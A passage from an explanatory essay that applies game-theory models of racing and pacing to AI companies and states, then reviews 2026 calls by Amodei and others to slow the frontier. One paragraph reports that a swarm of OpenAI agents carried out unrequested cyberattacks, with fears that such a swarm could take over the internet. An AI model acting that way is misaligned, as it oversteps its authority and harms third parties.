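In the first three rows, faster depreciation makes pacing more attractive without making racing less stable. The last row probably describes AI better. If customers respond strongly to small differences in capability, both a company's own progress and its rival's matter more, so α and β rise together. The joint benefit of pacing is then the same as in the second row, but companies could stay stuck in a race at almost any plausible level of danger.

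Fudenberg and Koh give an example of a company with a small lead that slows down against a rival that never will. The leader stays safe until the rival catches up, and then it has to race anyway. Slowing down is worth 0.3396 to the leader, and racing from the start is worth 0.3448. That is only 1.5% more, but a profit-maximising company would race.

A leader that agrees to pace also gives up its lead. In Fudenberg and Koh's version of pacing, a company that is behind keeps racing until it draws level, and the leader waits for it. A leader four months ahead that slows to half speed loses its lead over eight months. The optimists have a point here, because a leader with a short lead has less to give up.

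How short a lead must be before the leader will give it up depends on how fast capabilities become obsolete. With a hazard of 10% and the values in the second row, a leader would rather let its rival catch up than race forever if it is no more than ten months ahead. With the values in the last row, the limit is about four weeks. A week's lead is worth much more when customers leave quickly, so a leader may be unwilling to give up even a lead that looks trivial.

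Faster safety research makes pacing worthwhile at lower levels of danger and makes a race harder to sustain. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the two bars in the second row fall from 7.5% to 3% and from 15% to 6%. However, Fudenberg and Koh show that if the hazard starts at zero and rises steadily past the threshold, some risk of getting stuck in a race remains even when safety research is almost as fast as racing.

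### Secret progress

If each company can see what the other is doing, a company that cheats gains nothing, because the other starts racing immediately. But in practice, developers use models internally for weeks or months before releasing them, and some never release them.

Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a fixed delay between developing a model and deploying it, during which the rival can't see the model. A company that cheats can race for the whole delay while its rival paces, which gives it a lead of (1 − g) times the delay. The rival notices and speeds up only after the cheater has this lead.

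The equations give the longest delay at which pacing is still stable. The table compares slow obsolescence (the second row of the previous table) with fast obsolescence (the last row of that table). The joint benefit of pacing is the same in both columns.

| Hazard, per year | Longest delay, slow obsolescence | Longest delay, fast obsolescence |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 4 months | Under 2 weeks |
| 10% | 21 months | 2 months |
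| 12% | 45 months | 3 months |
| 15% | Any | 5 months |

This is the best support for the pessimists. OpenAI presented o3 almost four months before releasing it. A delay that long would undermine pacing in three of the four rows with fast obsolescence. The exact figures depend on values I made up, but fast obsolescence clearly leaves much less room for secrecy.

The model may exaggerate the reward for cheating. In the model, the cheat keeps its lead forever because the rival can race but can't copy. If followers can distil the new AI system or imitate the methods behind it, the lead shrinks and cheating is less profitable. The disaster in the model also costs the companies only their own profits. Companies that cared about anyone else's losses would find it easier to pace.

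But the model also leaves out AI that speeds up AI research. In the model, a company's speed can't exceed 1, however good its secret AI system is, and a hidden system creates no danger before deployment. If a developer can use a hidden system to build the next one, it could turn a few months of cheating into a much larger lead, and some of the danger would come before rivals knew the system existed.

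Fudenberg and Koh suggest letting outside evaluators track what companies develop internally. Rivals would then find out sooner, as long as the evaluators can report what they see. A company might want to commit to being watched because it prefers pacing to racing and its rival won't pace without evidence.

### When speeding up always pays

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models the choice for two countries instead. Each country chooses once, without knowing the other's decision, between a baseline speed and a faster one that gives less priority to reducing risk. In the model, one or the other is certain to develop AGI. The first to do so gets payoff A and the other gets payoff B. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, A and B are not payoffs.

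If both countries choose the same speed, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance drops to x, below one half. If either accelerates, both also lose c, which represents the risk of catastrophe.

A country whose rival accelerates should always accelerate too, since it pays c anyway and would otherwise just reduce its own chance of being first. If the rival stays at the baseline, accelerating raises the country's chance of being first by 0.5 − x but brings on the cost c. It pays when

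(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

In that case, accelerating is better whatever the rival does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each country would be better off by c if neither accelerated. If c is larger than the left-hand side, mutual restraint and mutual acceleration are both stable, much as in the middle range of Fudenberg and Koh's model. The countries then mainly need to trust each other.

The optimists' and pessimists' arguments affect different parts of the formula. If a lead won't last, being first is worth little more than being second, so A − B is small. But if holding back quickly leaves a country behind, x is small too. Suppose A − B is 100 and x is 0.4. Accelerating is always the better choice unless the cost of catastrophe is at least 10. If x drops to 0.1, the cost has to be at least 40. If A − B then drops to 20, a cost of 8 is enough. Short leads therefore help restraint in this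 example, but only because A − B fell by a factor of five while x fell by a factor of four.

Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose repeatedly, with a chance p in each round that nobody develops AGI. In the meantime AI brings in some income: C for each country if both hold back, D for each if both accelerate, and F for a country that accelerates alone. If the countries each stick to one strategy, restraint is stable when

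((1 − p)/p) × ((0.5 − x)(A − B) − c) < C − F.

Suppose accelerating raises the expected prize by 30, p is 0.9, and accelerating alone earns 1 more per round than joint restraint. For restraint to hold, the cost of catastrophe then has to be above 39 instead of 30. In fast-moving markets, a country that accelerates alone probably earns more at first, so commercial competition makes restraint harder even when AGI is far off.

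The threat of retaliation can offset this. If both countries will accelerate forever once either breaks the agreement, and AGI is unlikely to arrive soon, restraint is stable as long as C is larger than D. The Red Queen effect makes a larger C plausible, since if both sides accelerated, they would spend more and neither would gain on the other. Restraint gets harder to sustain as AGI approaches, because fewer rounds are left to punish cheating.

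In the one-round game, countries lose nothing by slowing down together, because AGI arrives anyway and they share the same total prize. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies that slow down give up growth, which is more realistic. Abraham and colleagues also treat AGI as a single event with a winner, which suits the third view of racing better than the second. They acknowledge that the game would change if the follower had an advantage from building on the leader's work. The evidence on distillation suggests that such an advantage exists, though nobody knows whether it would apply to AGI.

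### Attacking before the balance shifts

Countries can attack their rivals, an option companies mostly lack. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon explained why a state might start a war it would rather avoid. A rising state can promise not to exploit its future strength, but nothing forces it to keep the promise once it is strong. A declining state that expects the promise to be broken may fight while its chances are still good. Robert Powell generalised the argument in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) and emphasised large, rapid shifts in power.

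A simple example shows why it matters how long the shift lasts. Two states share something worth 1 a year. War costs the attacker 1, and the winner keeps everything. The declining state would win 70% of the time today but only 30% from next year, so it can expect a share of 0.7 now and 0.3 later. If it values each year at 90% of the one before, a permanent decline costs it

0.4 × 0.9 / (1 − 0.9) = 3.6.

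The rising state can offer at most the remaining 0.3 this year as compensation. The declining state therefore loses more by keeping the peace than the 1 it would lose by going to war.

If the balance swings back after a year, the loss is only 0.36 and war makes no sense. With these numbers, the disadvantage has to last about five years before an attack is worthwhile. So a rival's AI lead of a few months shouldn't provoke an attack unless the rival can use it to gain a permanent advantage. The third view is the dangerous one here, because a government that believes it could attack even if the view is wrong.

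A leader whose advantage is about to end may be tempted to impose terms while it still can. Some people urged the United States to do this during its nuclear monopoly, but the government never did. A shorter lead leaves less time either to prepare such a move or to negotiate instead.

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that this kind of threat can be a source of stability. They expect that if a state saw a rival about to achieve dominance through AI, it would sabotage the project, first with cyberattacks and then, if necessary, with strikes on data centres. If every major power knows that its rivals can and will do this, none has much reason to try for dominance. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

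Short leads make this threat stronger in one way. A state four months behind only has to delay the leader by four months to draw level, and cyberattacks might manage that without anyone bombing a building. But there are serious objections:

- **Detection.** A state has to notice the project in time. Satellites can see a data centre but not a better training method. Abraham and colleagues make the same point about agreements: a country can't punish cheating that it doesn't detect.
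- **Red lines.** AI improves in many small steps, so it's unclear which step would justify an attack. A missile launch is much easier to identify.
- **Recovery.** Sabotage destroys hardware or time. A developer that has backed up its model and its methods can start again elsewhere.
- **Escalation.** An attack on a nuclear power's data centres could start a war. A rival may doubt that anyone would take that risk to stop a training run.

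A state that is ahead could also use the same attacks to lengthen its lead, and its target couldn't easily tell which motive was behind them. The threat seems most credible against a huge, visible project that depends on a few data centres, and least credible against progress that comes mostly from software.

### The pacing debate of 2026

In June 2026, Anthropic suggested in a post that the world might benefit from a slowdown in AI development, provided that global peers agreed and someone could enforce it (Bloomberg, *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters*, 2026). According to Fudenberg and Koh, more than 1,300 people signed an open letter in July asking the US government to support international work on the tools that pacing would need. They list the letter as a statement by employees of frontier AI companies.

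Dario Amodei made the best-known call for restraint on September 12, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He gave two reasons. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for, in an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. He worried that a similar swarm could take over the internet within 6–12 months.

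He didn't propose to stop training models. Developers would take enough time to make each model safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. His plan has three steps:

1. Every frontier developer gives evaluators from outside the company ongoing access similar to an employee's.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this is legally difficult and needs government support.
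3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step alone. That fits Fudenberg and Koh's model quite well, since evaluators reduce secrecy and a company can accept evaluators without slowing down. Amodei thought even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. He also made the optimists' case for restraint, arguing that developers could coordinate a slowdown without losing their commercial advantage or the United States' lead.

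Other leaders quickly agreed. The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown, in call echoed by rivals* reports support from Sam Altman and Elon Musk, and Fudenberg and Koh add Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Their support is weaker evidence of a coming slowdown than it may seem, because in the middle range of the models every developer would prefer joint pacing and can sincerely say so while continuing to race.

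Some critics object to who would be in charge. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes the risks worse but doubts that the industry should regulate itself, and he points out that Amodei's company was winning the race at the time. Karpf wants more public control, but Fudenberg and Koh mention a worry that government intervention would mainly protect established companies and their profits. Both objections are reasons to check who gains from any rule. For example, a limit on progress would benefit a leader if it also stopped followers from catching up.

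In Mowshowitz's reading of Anthropic's October prospectus, the company would accept evaluators on its own but would pace its development only if the whole industry did. Fudenberg and Koh's model predicts this behavior for a company that expects its rivals to keep racing.

A month later Anthropic went somewhat further. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect its model weights better and improve its alignment work. Amodei considers this a large sacrifice because the leading American developers are seldom more than a few months apart. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the start moved from November to January, and that staff found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues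 in the meantime. Anthropic said no security incident prompted the delay.

At the frontier's usual pace of 14 ECI points a year, a six-week delay is worth about 1.6 points. Claude Fable 5.2 had just taken first place by 5 points, so Anthropic could delay without falling behind. The delay was a real sacrifice, but a weak test of whether a developer would give up its position. It is also consistent with the model, in which only a leader can reduce the risk by slowing down alone.

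Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. The Straits Times notes that Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days. If a new model speeds up research by 20% compared with the one before it, a 14-day wait sets research back by a little over two days, because staff can still use the older model. A 60-day wait would set it back by ten days and a 90-day wait by fifteen. If a developer released a new model every two months, the longer waits would also keep its research at least one generation behind its best model.

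Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14-day wait wholly inadequate and thinks developers need to stop, as a driver would in thick fog near a cliff. He is right that the wait barely slows development. Amodei describes it as an experiment and says Anthropic may lengthen it, so it might be more useful as a precedent than as a way to slow development. A rule that every developer had already tried would be easier to write into law.

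Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He instead asks for legislation that would require risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators, and would limit both AI self-improvement and how fast the frontier advances. Such a law would bind all American developers at once, so none would have to slow down before the others, but it wouldn't cover Chinese developers, which were four to six months behind for most of 2026. He notes that the United States and China have set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, but that is far from an agreement on how fast to develop AI.

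Amodei also defends a "race to the top", in which a leading company adopts good safety practices and its rivals copy them to attract staff and customers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic's racing to stay in front also gets others to race towards superintelligence. He points out that, by Amodei's own account, a company can set an example without being first, though with less effect. The first four months of 2026 offer some support for this, since Anthropic still attracted customers and staff when it wasn't first on Epoch AI's index. If a company a few weeks behind has nearly as much influence as the leader, it can slow down a little without losing the influence Amodei wants to keep.
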